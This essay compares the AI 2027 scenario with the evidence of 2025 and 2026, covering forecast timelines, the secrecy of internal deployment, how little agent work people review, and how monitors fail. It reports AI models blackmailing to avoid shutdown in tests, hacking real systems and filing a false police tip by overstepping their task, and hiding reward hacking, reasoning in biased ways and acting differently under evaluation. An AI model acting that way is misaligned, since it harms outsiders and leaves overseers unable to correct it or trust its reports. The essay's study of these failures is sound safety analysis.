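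All contributors to the update now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed down. Their simplest methods gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. Their main model's median was February 2027 when they kept only the simulations in which AI was already speeding up progress 1.7 times. Also requiring a speedup of 1.2 times in May 2026 moved the median later again. If a superhuman AI researcher arrived in July and an AI that beats top experts arrived by the end of the year, overseers would have less than six months between the two. That is much closer to the pace of AI 2027 than to the long takeoffs that the December 2025 model had made more likely.

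Others thought the project had moved too far. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below half, and warned that small differences in how fast an exponential accelerates can shift dates a lot. He also reported that Paul Christiano saw a risk of AI takeover within six to twelve months. Mowshowitz sensibly concluded that a plan should work whether the crucial events come in 2027 or later.

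Tadepalli (2026, *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*) at first largely endorsed METR's findings but came to doubt how much of the acceleration was due to AI. METR had ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training, but not in that used for experiments. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more chips. According to a model by Ryan Greenblatt, doubling the usual growth rate of computing power for experiments would alone have made progress 1.24 times as fast.

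He also found it hard to believe Anthropic's staff, who said in informal polls that AI made their own work up to 12 times faster. Tadepalli calculated that with even a sevenfold speedup, Anthropic should prefer losing 98 per cent of its researchers to losing its best models. When OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep the newest AI instead of an older model, the median answer was 40 per cent of their colleagues or 30 per cent of their computing power, which implied a speedup of about 1.3 times.

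This dispute affects forecasts of takeoff speed as well as forecasts of its date. If AI caused most of the acceleration, better AI should produce more of it, and the feedback loop that AI 2027 describes has begun. If extra chips caused much of it, progress will slow when companies can't keep adding chips at that rate. METR's number is compatible with either explanation, and in the public version of its report, METR removed some of the evidence that would help outsiders judge which is right.

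Tadepalli's other main objection concerns the period after AI can do AI research. Sceptics of a fast takeoff often expect a delay then, because AI would still need to collect data in fields where results are slow or hard to judge. METR's study of Anthropic has no bearing on this objection. If the sceptics are right, a model like Agent-4 could exist for years before AI became better than people at politics, persuasion and everything else.

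Those years would help overseers only if they could still inspect the model. A delay would postpone Agent-5's mastery of office politics, but Agent-4 doesn't need that skill to hide its research or to design a successor that serves it. It only needs to be better at AI research than the people checking its work, and in these forecasts that ability comes first.

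## How internal deployment limits who can notice

In AI 2027, OpenBrain limits Agent-4 to internal deployment, meaning use inside the company, so few people get to check its work and hardly anyone outside OpenBrain knows it exists for the first month. A model deployed this way can help build its successor before any customer, academic or foreign government has seen it.

### Who knows about each model

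OpenBrain finishes training Agent-1 in late 2025 and releases it as an ordinary product in early 2026, after competitors have caught up with its previous model.

In January 2027, the only people who know everything Agent-2 can do are the team that works on it, OpenBrain's leaders and security staff, a few dozen American officials, and the Chinese spies who have been inside OpenBrain for years. In February, the company presents Agent-2 to the National Security Council, the Defense Department, and others, because the executive branch is more or less the only body that could stop the company and might find out anyway.

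In the AI Futures Project's story, OpenBrain also keeps Agent-3 in-house. By May the President has seen an early version, but America's allies know nothing about it. OpenBrain had agreed to share its models with Britain's AI Security Institute before deployment, but the agreement defines deployment as external, so it doesn't cover a model that only OpenBrain uses. New security rules that month also push some people out of the company, including employees sympathetic to AI safety, who OpenBrain fears might become whistleblowers.

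Outside evaluators first get access in July, a week before OpenBrain releases Agent-3-mini, a cheaper and less capable version of Agent-3. In August the White House gives its closest intelligence allies limited access to some copies of the full Agent-3. The public learns of Agent-4 only when someone leaks the safety team's memo in October.

| Model | Internal use begins | How the public finds out | Lag | Algorithmic progress during the lag, in human-only time |
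|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-1 | Late 2025 | Release in early 2026 | About 3 months | 4 to 5 months |
| Agent-2 | January 2027 | No release, but rivals' products come close to its ability in July | About 6 months | Nearly 3 years |
| Agent-3 | March 2027 | Release of Agent-3-mini in July | About 4 months | More than 2 years |
| Agent-4 | September 2027 | Leak in October | About 1 month | About 4 years |

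The last column multiplies each month by the story's AI R&D progress multiplier at the time, with rough values for the months in between. Agent-4 has the shortest lag in calendar time, though that depends on a whistleblower. Measured in progress, its lag is the longest, because OpenBrain is by then making about a year of algorithmic progress every week.

### Fewer people examine the model

Suppose each person who studies a model has a 1 per cent chance of finding the sign that settles whether it is misaligned. Thirty people working independently would find it 26 per cent of the time, and 300 people would find it 95 per cent of the time. Real employees are less independent because they share tools, assumptions and an employer, so adding outsiders should help more than adding the same number of colleagues. Adding people helps only if current methods can reveal the sign.

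Agent-3-mini's release doesn't make up for outsiders' lack of access to Agent-3, the model that runs OpenBrain's research. The evaluators have a week to test Agent-3-mini, and the finding that alarms them concerns biological weapons. Even if they had found Agent-3-mini perfectly honest, they would have learned little about how often Agent-3 lies to its developers.

### The change looks sudden from outside

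Between January and September 2027, people inside OpenBrain see AI's speedup of research grow from 3x to 4x, 10x, 25x and then 50x. They also see Agent-3's recorded lies become less frequent, but don't find out why. When Agent-4 produces odd results, the worried researchers can see them as the latest step in a trend.

A member of Congress who reads about Agent-4 in the *New York Times* has no such record to compare it with. The AI Futures Project says that most politicians, academics and journalists underestimate the pace of progress, partly because few have access to the newest models and it all sounds like science fiction. The leak still causes a huge backlash, but outsiders have only weeks to form a view before the committee votes on whether to keep using the model.

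Inviting a hundred experts into OpenBrain in October would let many more people examine Agent-4, but the public still would not know what earlier internal tests had found. OpenBrain could have provided that record by publishing its test results every month, although outsiders would still have been unable to examine the models themselves.

### Ngo's sketch of 2024

In *Twitter thread on AI takeover scenarios*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo (2024) described an earlier version of this danger, in which a company trains an artificial general intelligence (AGI) that can beat the best humans at almost any computer task. The AGI learns a helpful persona in training, but perhaps also a hidden one, much as Microsoft's Bing chatbot turned out to have an alter ego called Sydney that threatened users. A clever hidden persona would understand that it can't affect the world during testing, so it would wait.

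A misaligned AGI wouldn't have to wait for a public release to act. Because companies are competing hard, researchers would start using it to write code soon after its training ends. It would add tens of thousands of lines a day and be as good as the best human hackers, so it could slip in a subtle flaw and exploit it to gain unauthorized permissions. Ngo thought that having other AIs review the code would be unreliable, because inputs that make one model misbehave often work on unrelated models too. With privileged access to the company's servers, the AGI could corrupt its successor's training data, copy itself elsewhere or insert hidden instructions into the models that customers use.

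Ngo conceded that nobody knows when or how such a persona would arise. His sketch still shows a weakness in any safety test run just before release, since by then the model may have been writing the company's code for months. Unlike Ngo's AGI, Agent-4 doesn't need to break in, because OpenBrain puts it in charge of cybersecurity.

### Kokotajlo's argument against secrecy

In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025), Daniel Kokotajlo guessed that leading companies typically announced a new ability about three to nine months after developing it. He expected the gap to grow as companies approached AGI, because their leaders would fear a public backlash, faster competitors and government intervention. He also expected AI to do more of the research, so fewer people would need to know.

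A few dozen people would then be responsible for working out whether the newest model was trustworthy. A similarly small group of executives and officials would read their reports and decide which worries to dismiss. Kokotajlo expected companies to bring in the White House early, partly to protect themselves, since a President who already knew about the project would be more likely to see a whistleblower as a traitor. He thought the most likely result was a misaligned AGI that this small group believed to be aligned. If the AGI turned out to be aligned, the same group would have unprecedented power.

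He once thought openness would make things worse by intensifying the race. He changed his mind because he came to believe rivals would race about as hard as they could anyway, and China would find out whatever the American public knew. Stalin found out about the atomic bomb even though the Manhattan Project kept it secret from Congress. This argument is stronger for China than for competing American companies, which probably don't spy on one another as effectively and could learn something useful from a rival's disclosures.

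Kokotajlo proposed that once models reach certain test scores, companies should publish the results of their best internal models and a safety case, a document that explains why they think they aren't endangering the public. He also proposed that employees should be free to criticise the safety case, and that at least ten thousand outside researchers should get closely monitored access to every model in internal use. He estimated that this would put 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower into studying the models and the safety case. He admitted that the same few people would still make the decisions. He was also less confident in these proposals than in his overall argument.

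### Reasons to withhold a model

Misuse is a serious reason to keep a model from the public. In AI 2027, an evaluator fine-tunes Agent-3-mini on public data about biological weapons, and the model then gives amateurs very effective instructions. The government believes that terrorists with the weights would have a significant chance of destroying civilisation. But the model's safeguards are extremely hard to bypass while it runs on OpenBrain's servers. The risk of misuse is therefore a strong reason to guard the weights, but a much weaker reason to stop vetted researchers from questioning the model.

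Wide access would still carry some risk. If each of ten thousand researchers had a one in ten thousand chance per year of leaking something dangerous, the chance of at least one leak in a year would be 63 per cent. The harm would depend on what leaked, since a test score is far less useful to a terrorist than a method for removing safeguards.

Companies also worry about theft. In *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2027*, Kokotajlo says security experts at major AI companies have told him that China has probably penetrated the companies already and could take whatever it really wanted. If so, hiding a model's existence mostly keeps it secret from people who would never have stolen the model. Better security would reduce the risk of theft without hiding anything from the public, but it would slow the companies down.

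### Can a company afford to keep its best model secret?

A commenter on *Speculating on secret intelligence explosions*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, doubted that events would unfold this way. The commenter thought an AI that could cause an intelligence explosion would have enormous market value, and expected a lot of competition to build one. In Steven Veld's scenario, similar pressure leads companies to sell their newest models.

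Commercial pressure is a good reason to expect companies to release a model, but not necessarily their best one. In AI 2027, OpenBrain responds to its rivals' new products by releasing Agent-3-mini, which easily beats them, and keeps Agent-3 for its own research. The more a model speeds up research, the more research a company gives up when it uses its chips to serve customers.

### What companies did in 2026

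Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview is the closest real parallel to Agent-2 so far. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company made an early version available to its staff on 24 February, after an alignment review. It announced the model six weeks later, on 7 April. Build Fast with AI's *Claude Mythos* (2026) reports that news of the model leaked accidentally on 26 March, so outsiders first heard of it through a leak too.

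Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general sale because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. It gave selected partners access so they could fix their software. It also published a 244-page report on the model, the first time it had done so without a commercial release, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*. OpenBrain publishes nothing comparable about Agent-2. Six weeks is well below Kokotajlo's range of three to nine months.

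*Claude Mythos Preview System Card* quotes a passage from Anthropic's report in which the company said the model had seemed so reliable and well aligned that staff used it broadly, often with more freedom and less human involvement than earlier models. In rare cases the model had taken reckless measures to finish a difficult task, and earlier versions had occasionally seemed to hide this. Outsiders would not have known about these failures if Anthropic had chosen not to describe them.

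In June, Anthropic released its next model in two forms. Fable 5 is for general use and has safeguards that block tasks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5 has the relevant safeguards lifted, and only a small number of trusted partners can use it. Because both forms use the same underlying model, outside testing is far more informative than it is for Agent-3-mini. The release also shows that a company can limit misuse without hiding a model from everyone, although outsiders still don't learn what the company's newer, unreleased models are like.

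### What the rules cover

American oversight in 2026 was mostly voluntary and often depended on a public release. In May, Google, Microsoft and xAI joined OpenAI and Anthropic in letting the Commerce Department review models before their release, according to Claims Journal's *Google, Microsoft to Give US Agency Early Access to AI Models* (2026). Such an agreement can have the same gap as OpenBrain's promise to Britain, because a company may use a model internally for months before it plans a release.

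In June the President ordered officials to set up a voluntary framework for the most advanced models, according to Morgan Lewis' *Executive Order Promotes Public-Private Cooperation on AI Innovation and Security* (2026). The framework reportedly includes a 30-day government review, during which a company's own employees would have limited access to the model. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) notes that earlier proposals had often overlooked internal use. If companies followed such a rule for every new model, government testers could examine each one before its developer came to depend on it. But companies don't have to take part, and CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the government finalised the framework in August without publishing it.

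Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) reports that six AI companies signed another voluntary accord with the White House in September, covering internal controls, audits and board oversight. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that staff at CAISSI, the Commerce Department's AI centre, were informally reporting to a White House office, which raised concerns about the centre's independence. If the White House can influence the conclusions of the centre's testers, they do less to widen the small circle of people that Kokotajlo worried about.

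Some binding rules cover internal use. California's 2025 law on frontier AI requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from using their own models. But Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, conclude that existing and proposed laws mostly do not require companies to disclose how much of their research and decision-making they have handed to AI agents. Companies publish such figures voluntarily and sporadically, using their own measures. They usually publish a report on a model when they release it to the public, but the report on Mythos Preview came without a public release.

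### How little of the agents' work people read

Pistillo and his coauthors at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for scheming, collected figures suggesting that even a company's own staff see very little of what its agents do. In August 2026 about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at Anthropic at any one time. AI monitors on the company's most-used internal platform flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, or one or two in every thousand. People reviewed about 50 of those, which is one in 2,000 flagged transcripts and at most about one in a million of all transcripts. OpenAI's figures imply that it escalated between 0.001 and 0.01 per cent of its coding agents' sessions for review.

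These numbers cover only dedicated safety reviews, so they leave out whatever engineers notice while working with the agents. A low rate of review may also be fine if the monitors flag the right material for people to read. The number of serious problems that get past both the monitors and the human reviewers matters more. Pistillo and colleagues found no company that had published a test of how many such problems its reviewers miss.

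One proposal is to plant flaws in AI agents' work, such as a code change with a hidden back door, and count how many nobody catches. American airports do something similar when they project images of fake weapons onto screeners' X-ray displays. The test would give governments a number they could compare across companies, but it would miss any kind of sabotage that the people planting the flaws hadn't thought of.

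They also argue that governments should know how long companies take to respond. In one incident that OpenAI disclosed, a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes, a person began looking at it three minutes later, and the company stopped the run after two and a half hours. A large incident could take far longer. If it produced 5,000 flags and staff kept reviewing 50 a week, reading them all would take nearly two years, though a company could presumably move faster in an emergency.

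People at these companies still make the most important decisions, such as whether to deploy a model. Pistillo and colleagues want companies to list the decisions they will never hand over to AI, and to test whether staff reject bad proposals from AI agents. They cite a trial in which AI agents had secret instructions to favour one option, and people chose that option 86 per cent of the time. It is harder to tell how much the agents influenced them without knowing how often they would have chosen it unaided. But if agents can sway people this easily, a misaligned model could steer a company's important decisions even with a human in charge of each one.

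## What the evidence of 2025 and 2026 says about the stages

People at AI companies review very little of what their agents do, so most evidence about real misalignment comes from laboratory tests and incidents discovered afterwards. This evidence fits the early stages of the scenarios fairly well. Models misbehave visibly, developers correct them, and it is often unclear what the correction changed. There is much less evidence of anything like Agent-4, which deliberately hides that its goals differ from its developer's.

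### From staged blackmail to quieter failures

In his 2021 essay, Kokotajlo imagined researchers tempting models with honeypots. Anthropic ran similar tests in 2025, placing Claude Opus 4 in a simulated company where its continued operation seemed at risk. The Jerusalem Post reports that the model engaged in blackmail or other insider misconduct in as many as 96 per cent of the scenarios. In one run, it read emails suggesting that the company would shut it down, then threatened to reveal a fictional executive's affair. Models from other developers behaved similarly.

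The 96 per cent figure is a maximum, from situations that put the model under pressure. It shows that the model would do such things in those situations, but not how often it would do them in ordinary work.

Anthropic has since reported substantial progress on the original blackmail tests. Its later case studies describe less obvious failures, in which models altered records, hid a code change, mislabelled a transcript or coached a person to act for them. Some of these models had motives that conflicted with the user's instructions, such as protecting another model or influencing an evaluation.

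AI 2027 predicts this order, with blatant failures fading and subtler ones remaining. But researchers would probably report failures in this order anyway, because once they have dealt with blatant ones such as blackmail, they look for failures that are harder to spot. The mislabelled transcripts are a worrying example of a subtler failure, since developers use such records to judge whether a model is safe.

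### The incidents of 2026

In AI 2027, the public sees few dramatic failures after 2024, but in 2026 the real public saw many. Pistillo and colleagues describe that year's events as the first series of real incidents in which companies lost control of their agents, though in ways that people could still contain. They say the incidents involved all the leading AI companies and all began with internal deployment. They cite reports that, among other incidents, OpenAI agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face, Google's Gemini hacked three companies, and Meta's AI hacked another.

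In September, Anthropic described four incidents in which Claude models attacked real systems during capture-the-flag exercises, which companies use to measure a model's hacking ability. In these exercises, the model has to break into a target machine and retrieve a hidden piece of data. An outside partner had built the exercises and left the internet connected by mistake, although the instructions stated that the model had no internet access. The models worked alone for roughly 10 to 34 hours per run, without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic puts on its released models.

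| Model | What it did | What it concluded about its surroundings | What made it stop, or might have |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed | Repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation | In reruns, only unambiguous evidence that the internet was real |
| Internal research model | Broke into unrelated companies' accounts | Ran checks and decided it was on a full copy of the internet | Stopped when it realised its mistake, but carried on in most reruns |
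| Claude Opus 4.7 | Copied user data in bulk from a real company and deleted records | Knew the company was real, but assumed it was part of the exercise | In reruns, clues that nobody had authorised the attack often stopped it |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it failed to abort its task | Anthropic has not studied this case in the same depth | Not yet studied |

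Britain's AI Security Institute had a similar experience with Mythos 5, although the institute had given the model internet access on purpose. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the scope of the test in 9 of 43 runs (21 per cent) and affected real people and organisations. The model had been told to hack something and had its safeguards removed, so the rate is weak evidence of how it behaves in ordinary use.

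Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) covers less serious cases. Claude models ran commands on a server by exploiting a basic software flaw, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and got around limits on data access. Some of the websites involved belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal effect on the outside world.

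In one incident, described in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Anthropic had asked Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, to make up and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page was about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and had a form for tips. The model submitted a tip saying it remembered seeing someone who matched the description, though the page contained no description. Its instructions prohibited logging in, buying things and entering personal data, but didn't mention forms. The website marked the tip as spam, and nobody investigated it.

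### Competent hackers, careless about harm

The attack by Mythos 5 was less crude than the police tip. The model used login details leaked by one of the systems that had installed its software to get into a security company's database. But Anthropic found no sign in any of the four incidents that a model had a goal beyond its exercise, worked with other copies or tried to hide what it had done. It blamed recklessness, meaning that the models kept trying to finish the task even when this could do harm, and biased reasoning, meaning they interpreted evidence in whatever way let them continue. The October report describes most of its cases in similar terms. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) quotes the company's word for this pattern, "persistence", which means working around a restriction when the model should have stopped.

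The real incidents therefore most closely resemble the story of Neuro-2, which removes a safety check in a hospital's software because training rewarded speed. Neuro-2 is dangerous because it doesn't care enough about anything outside its task. Agent-4, by contrast, has plans of its own, and the incidents give little reason to think that any of these Claude models did.

An incident can take months to find. The case involving Opus 4.6 happened in January 2026, and Anthropic discovered it in August. Haiku 4.5 sent its tip on 18 July, and Anthropic told Philadelphia's police about it on 7 October, 81 days later. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Live monitoring can be much faster. In the OpenAI case, a monitor flagged an agent within 15 minutes.

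A seven-month delay would matter far more at the pace of AI 2027. If Agent-3 had broken into another company in April 2027, OpenBrain would have found out in November. By then OpenBrain would have built Agent-4 and already been using its successor, Agent-5.

### Six weeks with the wrong explanation

When Anthropic first disclosed three of the four incidents on 30 July, it called them closer to operational failures. The models had regularly written in their chain of thought that the internet they could reach was simulated, and Anthropic accepted this as the reason for the attacks. Six weeks later, it withdrew that explanation and regretted making such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

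It had changed its mind after testing Mythos 5 in several ways:

- It restarted the model from various points in the record and edited the evidence in front of it. Stronger signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to mention possible harm, but hardly changed what it did.
- It showed individual pieces of evidence to fresh copies of Mythos 5 without the earlier context. They were much more likely than the original to conclude that the system was real.
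- It asked the model about its actions afterwards. The model admitted possible harm more readily when told that no outside observer would see its answers.
- It examined the model's internal activity, which weakly suggested that some of its statements were more confident than its internal state, or inconsistent with it.

In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain's team similarly isolates copies of Agent-4 and compares their answers. In the story, the contradictions lead to proof within weeks. Anthropic's tests were less conclusive: they showed that Mythos 5's reasoning was flawed in ways that suited its task, but not whether it knew the truth and wrote something else or had come to believe something convenient.

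AI 2027 predicts something like the second possibility. It describes training that gradually distorts a model's honesty, so that the model sincerely accepts whatever conclusion lets it get on with its work. Mythos 5 behaved much like this, but Anthropic didn't find the predicted cause or any single root cause. It found biased reasoning in the model's training records, but the rate didn't rise as training went on, which suggests that training wasn't directly rewarding it.

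Anthropic has accepted that Mythos 5 was misaligned, and the evidence for this is decisive. There are only warning signs that the model was knowingly deceiving anyone. METR has agreed to investigate independently, initially for eight weeks, with access to the records and Anthropic's staff.

The incidents also show that catching misalignment depends heavily on who is looking and how hard. Anthropic went back to check even though it had a plausible innocent explanation and reason to publish quickly. A company in OpenBrain's position, with a rival two months behind, might never have done so.

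### Reasoning that people can still read

In AI 2027, OpenBrain switches to neuralese in March 2027. That date has not arrived, but there is some evidence about whether companies are already moving that way. In its September assessment, Anthropic wrote that it mainly read the models' chains of thought. All three models it studied in depth, including an unreleased research model about as capable as Mythos 5, alternated between written reasoning and actions. So at least one leading company still used readable text in its most advanced models, though this doesn't show what OpenAI or Google use internally.

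Models appear to reason in English, which is good news by the standards of AI 2027, but the evidence that this reasoning is faithful is weaker. Anthropic warns that models don't always write down everything they are thinking, and Mythos 5's written reasoning misled its readers for six weeks.

The slowdown ending relies on Safer-1 being unable to plot anything substantial without writing the plot down. Readable reasoning failed as a safeguard in a different way with Mythos 5, because someone searching its chain of thought for a plan to deceive Anthropic would have found what seemed to be an honest mistake.

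Even so, the investigation would have been much harder without readable text. The investigators noticed that when Mythos 5 saw signs that the internet was real, it sometimes remarked that its next step would work whether the internet was real or simulated. That remark is a good clue that its decisions didn't depend on the internet being simulated. The investigators also used the text to choose where to restart the model and what evidence to change. If the model had reasoned in neuralese, they would have had only its actions and some vectors that are hard to interpret.

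### Does correction remove a fault or hide it?

Cotra argued that penalising the deceptions people catch may teach a model to avoid getting caught. The most direct support is the OpenAI result, mentioned in Dwarkesh Patel's interview, that models kept cheating but stopped writing about it.

An Anthropic experiment from November 2025 bears on whether small-scale cheating can grow into something worse. Researchers trained an experimental model on real coding tasks the company had used to develop Claude. According to IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'*, the model began hiding its intentions, cooperating with malicious actors and sabotaging safety tools, though nobody had trained it to do so. According to the headline, it hid dangerous intent 70 per cent of the time. The study's title attributes this wider misalignment to reward hacking. Cotra had left open whether training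 would lead to concealment, and in this experiment it did.

There is also evidence that correction can work. Anthropic tested its models for biased reasoning with a new evaluation. Biased reasoning had generally become less common since the Claude 4 series, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 had the lowest rates. Adding more alignment exercises to reinforcement learning also lowered the rate. Anthropic had kept the evaluation out of training, so the models are unlikely to have improved by learning its particular questions.

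Anthropic also rebuilt the misconfigured exercise as a simulation. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, while Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30 per cent of the time. The remaining 30 per cent is hard to interpret because in every such case the model first wrote, correctly this time, that its surroundings were simulated.

Suppose two models each do harm in 30 of 100 simulated runs. The first can reliably tell a simulation from the real internet, and does harm only because nobody will get hurt in a simulation. The second calls any setting a simulation whenever that is convenient. Both get the same score in the simulated exercise, but on the real internet the first would do no harm and the second might do as much as before.

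The usual worry about evaluation awareness is that a model will recognise its tests and behave well in them, as Agent-4 does, so its results look too good. But the real models wrote that they were in a test, or assumed that their target was part of one, and caused harm outside it. In both cases, developers can't infer real behaviour from test behaviour unless they know what the model believes about its situation.

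Pistillo and colleagues cite the official reports on several 2026 models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Meta's Muse Spark, as evidence that models increasingly recognise when they are being evaluated and behave differently when they do. A lower rate of misbehaviour in tests can therefore mean that training has improved the model, that the model has become better at recognising tests, or both.

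Researchers can check how reliable a good alignment test result is by giving the same test to a model they have deliberately made misaligned. Anthropic researchers built such a model, called Hacker-Opus, and Pistillo and colleagues report that standard alignment evaluations failed to distinguish it from production models. In AI 2027, OpenBrain's safety team gets its clearest result from the same kind of experiment in September 2027, about a year after the real result.

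Hacker-Opus shows that the production models' good results on those tests are weak evidence that they are aligned. It doesn't show that any production model is misaligned, since its makers trained it to be misaligned. More thorough methods may do better. An Anthropic study from January 2026 found that auditing a model before deployment can catch an overt saboteur. But the audits before the release of Mythos 5 gave no warning of faults as serious as those it showed in the incident. Anthropic explains that it had never tried an exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and couldn't be solved within the permitted targets. It has since added one, and expects that other gaps remain.

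OpenBrain patches Agent-3's bad behaviour without knowing whether it has fixed the cause or only a symptom. Anthropic is in a somewhat better position, because it publishes its failures and tests its fixes on evaluations it hasn't trained on. But it too has made a fault less common without finding its cause.

### AI systems as overseers

In almost every scenario, weaker or older models do most of the monitoring. Anthropic tested its monitors on the three incidents it studied in depth. Its new monitors that can block actions as they happen caught this kind of behaviour reliably. The cybersecurity classifiers on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three attacks, and the action classifiers in Anthropic's coding product would have blocked two.

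Another set of monitors, which read the models' reasoning afterwards, caught the research model and Opus 4.7 but missed Mythos 5, because its reasoning convinced them that nothing real was at stake. As far as Anthropic could tell, Mythos 5 hadn't been trying to fool anyone. A monitor that accepts a sincere but bad excuse would presumably accept an insincere one too, so companies have good reason to judge a model's actions separately from the reasons it gives for them.

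These results probably make oversight look somewhat better than it is, because Anthropic already knew about the incidents when it ran the tests. Pistillo and colleagues describe a better method, in which Apollo Research planted failures of varying severity in real records of agents' work and measured how many the monitors missed. They warn that even this method may overstate how well oversight works, since people and models behave differently when they suspect a test. They also note that monitors may share blind spots with the agents they watch, and that agents at OpenAI have started work with monitoring switched off.

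In the stories, AI does more than watch for bad behaviour. In the slowdown ending, Safer-2 and its successors also do most of the alignment research, and humans rely on them to identify which ideas are sound.

In one Anthropic project that Pistillo and colleagues cite, AI agents designed every experiment, and people contributed little of importance beyond setting the direction. Agents can check their own progress when results are easy to measure, but nobody has a reliable way to measure whether a model like Agent-4 is scheming.

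Baig, Joren and Benton tested the other skill in *TASTE*. They asked models to pick the better safety proposal in each of 92 pairs. The best model agreed with experts' labels 60 per cent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for humans. Guessing would give 50 per cent. With only 92 pairs, the model's score has a margin of error of about 10 points either way, so it may have done little better than chance. The human figure is also fairly low, which suggests that experts often disagree about which safety work is worth doing.

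Companies are relying on AI to do research before this problem is solved. Pistillo and colleagues quote Anthropic's own figures, in which Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. "Led" means that the model did most of a task from a general request while a person supervised.

### How far the grading of AI 2027 reaches

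In February 2026, the AI Futures Project graded its own predictions for 2025 and estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the pace in its scenario. That figure depends a good deal on the averaging method. Seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, so the project first averaged within each category, which gave 58 to 66 per cent. Averaging the individual predictions gave 75 per cent, and their median was 84 per cent.

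Individual predictions varied widely in accuracy. AI 2027 predicted that scores on a well-known programming benchmark would rise from 72 to 85 per cent by the middle of 2025, but they reached only 74.5. OpenAI's annual revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the $18 billion in the scenario. The leading American companies were zero to two months apart, whereas in the scenario OpenBrain leads its rivals by three to nine.

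These measures cover benchmark scores, the length of tasks that models can complete, revenue, company valuations, AI's effect on research speed, and computing power, but not alignment. The project's list of things to watch in 2026 doesn't include a measure of alignment either. Its comments on alignment cover only one short passage, about Agent-1, which it mostly left ungraded, though it noted MechaHitler as a possible counterexample.

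One reader asked why the descriptions of Agent-1 were graded as mostly correct when, by the project's own graph, no existing model could yet do tasks as long as Agent-1 could. A model's failures depend partly on its abilities, so if no model like Agent-1 existed by the end of 2025, nobody could have tested the story's claims about how it misbehaves.

Another reader pointed out that the public seemed to get the best coding models only about a month after the companies did. An AI Futures writer agreed in the comments and said he had forgotten to mention it. In the story, outsiders wait about three months for Agent-1. The project also noted in the comments that its grading stopped at the end of 2025, so the grading excludes 2026, when the serious incidents happened.

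FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) informally compared Claude Mythos Preview with the AI 2027 scenario in April, after Anthropic announced the model. Its writer, who had worked on the original forecasts, was struck by how many details matched. Mythos Preview had gained powerful hacking abilities as a side effect of getting better at coding, as Agent-1 does. When researchers told it to break out of a restricted environment in one test, it succeeded and emailed one of them. Anthropic also kept the model from the public, as OpenBrain does with Agent-2. The writer judged that it had not yet reached Agent-2's ability to survive and copy itself.

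These are good matches for what the models could do and how the company responded. They provide little evidence about motives, since the researchers had told the model to escape. The writer also conceded that a story is hard to grade, because nobody can count how many of its details were right. In later updates in 2026, the AI Futures Project revised its dates and takeoff speed estimates, so almost none of the claims that matter most for detection, those about how training changes a model's goals, have been graded.

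### The cases nobody caught

All evidence of real misalignment comes from cases that someone noticed. Anthropic's search for further incidents illustrates how much such evidence can show. Its first scan covered about 141,000 records and missed a group that included the January incident. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records for signs of internet access, which left 9.2 million for Claude to review. This search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious.

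Finding all four incidents is reassuring, but four is a small sample. A search with a 50 per cent chance of catching each incident would find all four about 6 per cent of the time. With a 70 per cent chance, it would find all four 24 per cent of the time, and would have a 30 per cent chance of missing a fifth incident. The true catch rate could easily be as low as 70 per cent, and it could be lower still for incidents unlike the known ones, because the people who designed the search already knew what those four looked like.

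The search also looked for models that had reached the internet, so it would not have found an agent on Anthropic's own computers that quietly did poor safety research, as Agent-4 does in AI 2027. Pistillo and colleagues cite a 2026 OpenAI report on covert underperformance in safety research tasks, so companies are at least looking for such behaviour.

Concealment makes the problem worse because investigators find fewer of the cases that involve it. Suppose models leave the evidence in plain view in 100 incidents and hide it in another 100. If investigators catch 80 per cent of the first group and 5 per cent of the second, they will find 80 open incidents and 5 hidden ones. About 94 per cent of known cases will then involve no concealment, even though models hid the evidence in half of all cases. Investigators would therefore expect to find mostly careless models like Mythos 5 whether or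 not more careful ones exist.

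## Objections to stories as forecasts

The incidents of 2026 can't show whether models more careful than Mythos 5 exist, so anyone who takes the later chapters of *AI 2027* seriously relies partly on argument. Some critics object mainly to the dates, while others raise problems that would remain even if the dates were right.

### How likely is a long chain of steps?

In *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote that the story reminded him of the Linda problem, an experiment showing that extra detail can make a story easier to believe while making it less likely to be true. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described a politically active woman called Linda, and most people thought she was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. That can't be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

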